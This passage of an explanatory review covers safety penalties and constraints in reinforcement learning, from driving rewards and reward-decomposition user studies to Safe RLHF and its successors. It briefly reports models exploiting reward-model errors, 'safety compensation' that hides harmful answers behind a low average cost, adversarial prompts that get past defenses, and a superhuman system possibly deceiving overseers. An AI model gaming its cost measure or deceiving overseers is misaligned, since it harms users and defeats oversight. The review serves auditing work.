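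Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, designers choose the final weight in advance, which they can't do with a multiplier, so an auditor can test it before training begins.

Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the audit, replaced the usual sum of many terms with a simpler reward. Their car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and earns them more slowly while it is speeding or driving uncomfortably. A collision ends the trip and subtracts 1 point. They kept that penalty small so that the car would start driving. Their published formula gives about 49 points for a crash halfway, 0 for staying parked and 100 for arriving, so it fails the crash test too.

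Yet their trained car hit other vehicles much less often than Roach did, with 0.36 collisions against 2.42 on the benchmark's measure, though it also had 30 times as much training data. Losing half the available points seems a reasonable deterrent when the car can drive safely. The failed test would matter more when it can't, as in heavy snow, and should stay where it is.

The result can also depend on what the auditor assumes happens after a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives its simulated cars 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 per collision, and lets them continue after a crash. A car that crashes and stops scores −0.75, which is worse than staying parked, but one that crashes once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked.

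Recent reward functions vary in how easily an outsider could test them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the reward for the whole stretch with −5, so progress just before a crash can't offset the penalty. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each simulated driver a random collision weight to create a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. Its formula therefore has no single trade-off between collisions and other rewards, and an auditor would need to know which weight a particular driver received.

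Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. They object that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in complex traffic, where nobody can list every behavior that a reward function might encourage. The objection is fair for the search for loopholes, but less so for the crash test, which needs only three imagined trips. They suggest starting with software that generates dangerous situations automatically. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea of comparing trips by measuring how closely a reward function's ranking of trips matches a person's, and warns that unreliable stated preferences make the result unreliable.

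### Would a budget have been clearer?

If the intersection team had stated its tolerance for crashes as a budget of "at most one collision per 0.11 km", readers could have compared it with human crash rates without needing the time limit or the length of a step to calculate it. A team would probably not publish such a number, and this team probably never chose it, since it follows from weights they tuned for other reasons. A budget that lax could also lead to worse driving than the penalty of 10, because the car would gain nothing from further caution once it was within the limit.

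A limit on collisions per kilometer can also obscure how safely a car drives. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar figure from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, the distance between occasions when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious the averted outcome would have been. Safety drivers who step in early can lower it while increasing the distance between collisions, so a reader needs both figures. A plain collision count also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as hitting a pedestrian at speed, a fault that Abouelazm and colleagues find in simple collision penalties.

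A car could also stay within its collision budget while earning task reward for sitting at green lights. An auditor would still need the task reward's terms and weights to find that out.

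## Multi-objective agents and whether people understand them better

A learner trained on a combined driving reward receives only the total, so an auditor has to recover the terms and weights from the formula. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the learner instead receives a vector after each step, which lists a separate reward for each thing people care about. The courier robot's vector would have two entries, one for deliveries and one for violations, with violations counted as negative. Advocates expect this to help people see the available trade-offs before choosing one, and see which rewards lie behind an agent's choices. The case for choosing a trade-off after seeing the options is mostly mathematical, but several research groups have tested whether people understand an agent better when its rewards are itemized.

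### Choosing after seeing the options

With several objectives, there is often no single best policy. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three of the courier's routes are on it, since the routes with more deliveries also have more violations. A route with a return of 7 and two violations would not be on the front, because the middle route is better on both objectives.

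A budget also selects a policy from the front, the one with the highest return among those within the limit. But people set a budget before training, when they may not know how much return they will give up. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) recommends computing a set of good policies first whenever people can't state their preferences in advance. The courier team would then see that going from one violation to none means three fewer deliveries, while going from one to four adds only two. It might well choose differently than if it had set a budget without knowing this.

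Hayes and colleagues object to the usual procedure, in which engineers choose weights for the objectives, train the agent, and adjust the weights until they find its behavior acceptable. The engineers see only the trade-offs they happened to try, and they make decisions that someone else should make. In one of the paper's examples, a reservoir has to supply farmers without flooding people living on its shores, and a local council or government should decide how to balance the two. The paper also compares two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The original team got acceptable results from one combined reward. A later team tried several trade-offs between speed and smoothness, and some of its policies were better than the original ones.

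An agent with a set of trained policies can also switch between them without retraining when preferences change, which Hayes and colleagues count as an advantage. The same flexibility makes it easier to give up safety for speed. A delivery manager with all three routes available could select the fast one on a busy afternoon. Comparing the policies shows how much slower the safer ones are, but somebody still has to control who may choose among them.

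### A policy that no fixed weight singles out

Under the two-violation budget that made the courier's multiplier oscillate, the best policy takes the fast route one time in three and the middle route otherwise, for a return of 10/3 + 16/3, or about 8.67. No fixed penalty singles it out:

| Policy | Return | Violations | Score at penalty 0.5 | Score at penalty 2/3 | Score at penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
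| Fast | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7.33 | 6 |
| One-third fast, two-thirds middle | 8.67 | 2 | 7.67 | 7.33 | 6.67 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.33 | 7 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mixture comes first only when the penalty is exactly 2/3, where it ties with the fast and middle routes, so a learner would have no reason to prefer it to either.

Mixing is not always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose between medicines at random. They also distinguish cases where people care about the average over many runs from those where each run matters, and the mixed courier meets its budget only on average.

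If the team insists on a single route, fixed weights can miss a good option in another way. For example, a canal route might have a return of 8.5 and two violations. No other single route has as high a return with as few violations, so it belongs on the front, and it is the best single route under a budget of two violations. It beats the fast route only if the penalty is above 0.75, and the middle route only if the penalty is below 0.5, so no penalty selects it. On a graph of return against violations, the canal route lies in a dent, or concave region, below the straight line joining the fast and middle routes.

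Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much of a front is lost when scalarization turns several rewards into one number. In their main test, a simulated submarine has to trade treasure value against time, because the more valuable treasures are farther away. The front is concave and has ten solutions. Shah and Jeewa trained with 11 pairs of weights, from all weight on treasure to all weight on time, and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sums found only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

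They also tried Chebyshev scalarization, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. This rule can select options that lie in dents in the trade-off curve. If the ideal courier has a return of 10 and no violations, and the weights are 0.6 on return and 0.4 on violations, the rule selects the canal route, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.9, compared with 1.2 for the middle route and 1.6 for the fast one. On the submarine task, however, the rule found only three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options during training instead of scoring them with weights, found nine.

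The two solutions from the weighted sums scored 97% of the maximum hypervolume, a common summary measure of the area that a set of solutions covers on the graph. A reader who saw only this score would not have guessed that eight of ten options were missing.

Alternating between solutions that fixed weights do find can make up for the ones they miss, so the result counts less against fixed weights than it first appears. One solution that the weighted sums missed collects treasure worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46. A submarine that went for the farthest treasure about 85% of the time and the nearest otherwise would average about 15.9 with the same penalty. The missing solutions matter mainly to someone who needs every trip to balance treasure against time. In a second environment, with three objectives, the weighted sums found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule. Pareto Q-learning could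 not run there because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and there were too many combinations.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing a scalar reward, a single number, is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a general method for maximizing it would cover special cases such as multi-objective learning. One of their examples is an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

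Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute nearly all of this. They argue that methods for vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector of length one. Weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance, whose relative importance shifts with circumstances, even though evolution may select for reproduction alone. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

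They also argue that a single number can't express some preferences, such as a strict order of priority where safety comes first and performance only breaks ties. This is correct in general, but it matters less when the options are few. Any penalty above 3 makes the courier take the slow route, as a strict priority on safety would. The Minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues has a similar effect in tasks that end at the first unsafe state. But if the differences in risk between policies can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty can reproduce a strict priority on safety.

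For oversight, whether people can find out what went wrong afterwards matters more than whether one reward can produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single-objective agent can report little more than that its action maximized its reward, whereas a multi-objective agent can show which trade-off it made and what the alternatives would have produced. Hayes and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, give the example of a household robot that has broken a vase and whose owner asks why it didn't swerve. A robot with a single objective would answer that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner may then object that the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which calls for better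 predictions, or that so small a risk was worth taking to save the vase, which calls for a different trade-off.

Vamplew and colleagues propose building this into a cycle. The system computes a set of policies and selects one, an overseer reviews what happened, and the review can lead to a different selection, more training or a new objective. The overseer could be a person, the AI system itself or another AI, though using an AI would seem to give up much of the benefit. They concede that a superhuman system might deceive its human overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, but they think separate objectives would still make it more transparent than a single one.

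Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, make a more modest recommendation that doesn't require changing the learner. Even if training uses a weighted sum, they advise tracking each objective individually when evaluating the policy. If the reward for a step is

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α_K r_K

then the evaluation should report K separate totals, one for each r_j, without the weights. They did this for four simulated robots, trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and the number of safety constraints satisfied at each step. As they moved weight from the task to the constraints, violations soon fell, but too much weight on the constraints quickly hurt performance on the task. They plotted each constraint's violations separately, so a reader can see which rule a robot was breaking, which the merged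 cost in the Safety Gym study did not allow. They also warn that plots of the trade-offs don't work well beyond two or three objectives.

### Reward bars

The argument about the vase assumes that people can make use of itemized information. Researchers have tested this with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's predictions by type of reward. Many agents choose actions by predicting the total future reward that each one will lead to, known as its Q-value. A decomposed agent makes a separate prediction for each type of reward c and adds them up:

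Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where s is the situation and a is the action. A chart can then show one bar per type. With a penalty of 2, the courier's fast route would have a bar of +10 for deliveries and one of −8 for violations, while the middle route would have +8 and −2. Someone looking at the chart can see that the courier rejects the fast route because of the violations.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such reward bars on 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the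 parts of the input that most affect a prediction, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing it or any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, described the agent better than people who had not (p = .0123; chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one of 80 such experiments). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = .0858). Of the three groups given explanations, only the one given both kinds clearly did better than the group given none (p = .005). Some of the benefit may have come from the instructions, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, since participants received credit for saying that the agent tried to maximize its score.

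The bars also exposed a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behavior. The trained agent appeared to attack allies only when it had no other choice, yet it often predicted large losses from damage to allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes explored by acting at random, and its predictions still allowed for random attacks on allies after the exploration had stopped. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. They were only about one in eight of those who saw the bars, but a log of attacks on allies would not have shown the problem at all.

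Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation predicted the agent's move least accurately, and the group with no explanation did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything on the screen. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) later reanalyzed the predictions in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, in case the original all-or-nothing scoring had hidden a benefit. They gave partial credit for choosing a move that the agent had rated highly, and still found no significant difference between the groups.

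### Identifying an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized more, which is closer to an auditor's question. One study used simulated cars on a highway, with 127 participants after screening, and another used the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 159. Some participants saw short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers also varied whether the moments shown were picked at random or by a program that looks for situations where the choice of action matters most.

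The bars helped in both studies, with both selected and random moments, but the size of the benefit varied when an agent's preferences were close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants had to say which it preferred or whether it was indifferent. With selected moments, 55% of those who saw bars answered correctly, compared with 26% of those who saw videos. With random moments, the figures were 44% and 18%. One Ms. Pac-Man agent only slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating normal pills. For that agent, the bars made almost no difference with selected moments (31% against 30%). The choice of moments mattered more, as accuracy with random moments was 20% with bars and 12% with videos.

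Participants with bars were right more often than those who watched the selected videos, but they did not feel more confident. Asking users whether they understand an agent would therefore not have revealed the improvement.

The highway chart had no bar for the crash penalty, which a safety auditor would want to see. Its three bars stood for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right, but every car also lost 3 points for a crash. A crash ended the run, so a high risk of crashing would have shortened these bars with no indication of the cause. Participants could learn that a car valued speed over lane changes, but not how it weighed speed against a collision. The Ms. Pac-Man agents did have a separate component for dying.

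Even a separate bar for harm can mislead, because it shows points after weighting. If the courier's penalty per violation fell from 2 to 0.5, the fast route's violations bar would shrink from −8 to −2, although the route would still have four violations. A short bar can mean that the agent expects little harm or that its designers gave harm little weight. For two of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents, Septon and colleagues multiplied the penalty for dying by 0.01, so one expected death would lower the bar by about 0.1 instead of 10. A safety cost counted in violations per shift doesn't have this problem.

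In both papers, the agents still chose the action with the highest total predicted reward. No bar had a limit, so an agent would have accepted a predicted loss of 100 points on one bar for a gain of 101 on another. The benefits to participants therefore came from measuring the rewards separately, which did not constrain the agents or make them safer. Teams that prefer a combined reward can itemize the predictions in the same way and leave the objective alone. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the predictions did not noticeably reduce the highway agent's reward.

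### Newer studies with users

Researchers now often combine reward bars with other kinds of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) pairs the bars with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The bars help explain why the agent preferred an action, and the alternative outcome shows what it gave up.

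Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, offer some evidence on what people can learn from an undivided reward. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants tried to identify an agent's goal from various explanations. One explanation forecast the agent's total reward at each of the next 40 steps, without breaking it down by type. With this explanation, participants chose correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that small advantage came from the agent trying to lose a life, which participants could recognize by the minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

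Towers and colleagues did not test itemized rewards, so their study can't show whether these would have worked better. The most useful explanation was a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training, at 53% accuracy. Participants in Septon and colleagues' study learned more from bars than from videos, but they had a different task. They were asked which reward an agent valued more, which is almost exactly what the bars display, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited this task too well. Participants in Towers and colleagues' newer study were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track their accuracy.

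The study closest to a separate safety cost comes from Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024), in *xSRL*. They recruited 270 people to judge simulated agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker interfered with their actions. Some of the agents had a safety mechanism and others did not. One set of participants saw two numbers for selected moments, the expected task reward and the expected risk. Another saw a graph that summarized the agent's behavior over whole runs, and a third saw the graph with the two numbers added. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely:

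| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with both values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Participants did worst when they saw only the two numbers. Adding the numbers to the graph helped slightly with the protected agents but not with the unprotected ones, where readers most need to notice danger. No participant saw a single combined number, so the study doesn't show whether two separate numbers work better.

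Shefin and colleagues also compared safety mechanisms. Two of the protected agents had a separate policy for safety, and a third learned the task and safety together. The researchers expected separate policies to be easier to understand. When people saw only the numbers, they answered correctly 74.4% and 68.8% of the time for the agents with separate policies, compared with 63.3% for the jointly trained agent. When they saw only the graph, they answered correctly 80% of the time for one agent with a separate policy but only 40.2% for the other, compared with 73.3% for the jointly trained agent. These results only weakly support the recommendation in *xSRL* to keep the policies separate.

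Finally, participants had to say whether an agent with a safety mechanism or one without was safer. Of those who saw only the task and risk values, 93% chose correctly for one mechanism, 77% for another and 40% for the third. Guessing would give 50%. Of those who saw only the graph, at least 80% chose correctly for each mechanism. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to the graph showing how runs ended, which let participants see whether the agent had reached its goal or failed.

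## Safe RLHF: a separate cost model for a language model

A simulator can count how often a robot touches a hazard, but no simulator can count the harm in a chatbot's answers, so a separate safety cost for a language model has to come from a network trained to imitate human judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with such a cost and a stated limit on it. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. Several later methods each change one part of their method.

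Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability is 88%. The language model then trains to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

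Standard RLHF collects one preference per comparison, so annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better organized. Annotators could reasonably prefer either answer, and the data would not record their reasons.

### Two labels for each answer

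In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. They label it safe only if the answer poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then rank several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a refusal to help a would-be killer ranks above a fuller answer for harmlessness but below it for helpfulness.

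*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger public dataset from the same project, which has about 334,000 safety labels on roughly 100,000 distinct question-and-answer pairs. The dataset also has about 362,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Annotators seem to agree more often when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, however, agreement on the separate rankings was only 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe. An auditor repeating the labeling would probably do better to start with those yes-or-no labels.

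### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For two answers, of which annotators ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, its training loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂))

where C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the other's. The remaining terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Rankings alone couldn't do this, because adding 5 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. The labels give zero a meaning, and a limit needs one.

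In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched the human label for 95.6% of test answers, and the cost model ranked pairs of answers correctly 74.5% of the time. In the two later rounds, the sign matched for 84.5% and 85.9% of answers. By then the data included prompts that researchers had written to get past the language model's defenses, and the answers to these may have been harder to judge.

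### Training under a limit

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they maximized average reward under a limit on average cost, as constrained methods for robots do. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

During training, the program keeps a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs and uses it to update the multiplier:

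ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

In the first round, λ starts at 1 and the step size α is 0.01. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.05 and λ becomes about 1.05. If the average is 5 below, λ falls to about 0.95. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

The program computes separate training updates for reward and cost, then combines them with weights of 1/(1 + λ) for reward and λ/(1 + λ) for cost. The two have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has three-quarters of the weight at λ = 3. Each update to the language model still uses a weighted sum, as it did for the simulated robots.

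### From 53% harmful answers to 2%

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones. In each of three rounds, they generated answers, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

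On the team's own evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model. People also found the final model's answers more helpful, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. Its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which implies that people would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

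The fall in harmful answers doesn't show how much the separate cost contributed. The model also received three rounds of fresh data, and the team didn't put a model with a single reward through the same process. Two smaller experiments are more informative about the design. In one, annotators ranked answers by a single overall preference, and the team trained a model on that. BeaverTails gives the results, along with those for two versions that replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per category of harm. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca's:

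| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| One overall preference | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Highest output of 14 harm classifiers as cost | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Average output of 14 harm classifiers as cost | 69.4% | 59.1% |

Safe RLHF did much better than training on an overall preference, but the two runs differ in their labels and in whether they used a multiplier. The classifier runs had a separate cost and a multiplier and still did worse on harmlessness than training on an overall preference, so keeping a cost separate evidently doesn't help much if the cost model is poor.

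The other experiment kept both learned scores but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 again as the judge. An untested weight between 2 and 5 might have done better. All seven runs used separate labels and separate scores, so the results support adjusting the weight during training but don't show whether separate labeling helps.

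### What an auditor can use

Training this way gives a team two sets of comparisons, two scores for any answer, and a record of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues released their data and code, and the reward and cost models are also public, so outsiders can read and dispute the labels, train a rival cost model, or use the original cost model to score a different language model. Other researchers have done most of this.

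Dai and colleagues plotted each test answer by its reward and cost, for Alpaca and for the model after each round. Alpaca's answers are split almost evenly on either side of zero cost. After the first round, most answers shift toward lower costs. In the third round, answers shift toward higher rewards while most stay harmless.

The multiplier's history helps show how much the limit affected training. If the multiplier stayed close to zero, the model was training almost entirely for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues published the multiplier's curve for the first round, next to the moving average of cost.

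The limit is harder to interpret than a number of violations per shift. The formula for the labels implies that a single answer with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful, but many different shares of harmful answers could produce an average of −3. The team also trained a new cost model in each round, so −3 may not be the same standard in the second round as in the third. To compare rounds, they trained an additional cost model on data from all three.

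A single cost also does not show which of the 14 kinds of harm an answer might cause. BeaverTails acknowledges that its data has few examples of child abuse and animal abuse, and that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. A low cost on those subjects could mean that the answer is safe, or that the cost model was trained on too few examples to score it reliably.

### Nine safe answers and one harmful one

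Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +6. The average is (−9 + 6)/10 = −0.3, which meets a limit of 0. The multiplier then falls, even though one answer in ten is harmful. The model could lower its average further by making the nine safe answers more cautious and leaving the harmful one unchanged. If the harmful answer is always about the same subject, everyone who asks about that subject gets a harmful answer.

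Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. The ten answers above now have an average cost of 0.6. Safe answers train the model only to be helpful, while unsafe ones also carry a weighted penalty. The weight grows with each violation until it reaches a cap, and it never falls.

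Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the public Safe RLHF model, both trained from Alpaca-7B:

| Model | Average cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF's average cost is far below zero, yet nearly one answer in ten has a positive cost. RePO roughly halves that share and has a higher average reward. RePO was trained with the same cost model that scored its answers, so GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence. Because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure either judge's error.

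A team can detect safety compensation without changing its training method by publishing the share of answers with a positive cost next to the average cost.

### Confidence limits and whole distributions

An average measured on a small sample can also be low by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside before training, and then train under a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost. Afterwards they test the model on the reserved prompts. With a limit of 0, it passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost,

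mean + t·s/√m,

is zero or less. Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on m and the chosen confidence level. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and people decide what to do next, such as going back to the earlier model.

With the ten answers above, s is about 2.2 and t is about 1.8 at 95% confidence, so the bound is about 0.98 and the model fails. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound falls to about −0.19 and the model passes, although 100 of its answers are harmful. HC-RLHF protects against drawing conclusions from too few answers, but it still limits only the average cost.

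For an auditor, a test on reserved data that has a stated error rate and that a model can fail is an improvement on a training curve. But HC-RLHF drops the safety labels from the cost model's loss and learns only from rankings. The loss then doesn't set the zero point, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero may be a poor guide to how many answers people would call harmful.

RAD, the method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, looks at the whole distribution of costs and compares it with that of a reference model, normally the model before RLHF. Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher at any point in the distribution: its median no higher than the old median, its worst 1% no higher than the old worst 1%, and so on. Since that is hard to train for directly, RAD measures

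∫ max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq

and requires the result to reach a chosen minimum. Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of answers stay at or below.

This relaxed version can miss the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose the old model gives nine answers with a cost of 1 and one with a cost of 4, and the new model gives nine at −1 and one at 6. Nine answers have improved by 2, so the measure is 1.8, which does not count the worst answer's rise from 4 to 6. RAD also lets designers put more weight on the highest-cost answers. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the measure in this example is zero and the new model fails.

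In the paper's tests, RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. RAD also did better on harmful requests from a different source than its training data. Disclosing the choice of weights is useful because it shows how much the designers care about rare, severe harm. An auditor would also need the reference model, since being less harmful than a bad model is a low standard.

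### The case for a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate cost and the limit but drops the multiplier. Pandit and colleagues argue that multiplier methods guarantee the limit only on average over training. The courier robot that alternated between one violation and four had the same problem. In theory one could average the policies from different stages of training, but nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large language model. Tuning the multiplier also takes work.

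Their objective is

J_R − λ·max(J_C, 0)

where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and λ is a fixed weight. Below the limit there is no penalty at all, which makes this quite different from subtracting a fixed penalty for every violation. With a budget of one violation, the courier's fast route scores 10 − 3λ, the middle route 8 and the slow route 5, so any λ above 2/3 selects the middle route. A penalty on every violation worked only between 2/3 and 3. If the task reward grows fivefold, λ has to be above 10/3, and a weight of 100 works before and after the change.

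Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of zero or more. If that average can be negative, λ must be twice as large for the argument to hold.

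"Certifiable" is still a strong word for a guarantee that covers only the best possible policy. Training may not find that policy, and in practice the team used a moderate weight without working out R_max. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Their cost model scores answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Nine answers at 0.05 and one at 0.99 average about 0.14, so they would incur no penalty under a limit of 0.5.

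Human evaluators preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on harmlessness for 677 prompts and preferred Safe RLHF for 455, with 40 ties. On helpfulness, the new model won by 602 to 503, with 67 ties. Since the new model also had a different cost model, the team ran a further experiment to separate the two changes:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
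| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing the multiplier helped a little with the old cost model and a lot with the new one. The prompts and the new cost model's training data both came from the team's own collection, so the advantage could be smaller on prompts from other sources. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a separate cost needs an adaptive weight.

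The weight λ still matters in practice. At λ = 30, every answer was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. In theory, a large λ should not reduce helpfulness once the model is within the limit. Perhaps noisy estimates of the average cost triggered the penalty when it wasn't needed.

With the fixed penalty, an auditor can read the limit and the weight before training begins, and neither changes afterwards. Pandit and colleagues don't emphasize this advantage for oversight.

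### Does the learned cost match human judgment?

All these methods depend on the cost model's accuracy. If it scores a harmful answer as safe, enforcing the limit perfectly won't help, and the published average will include the same error.

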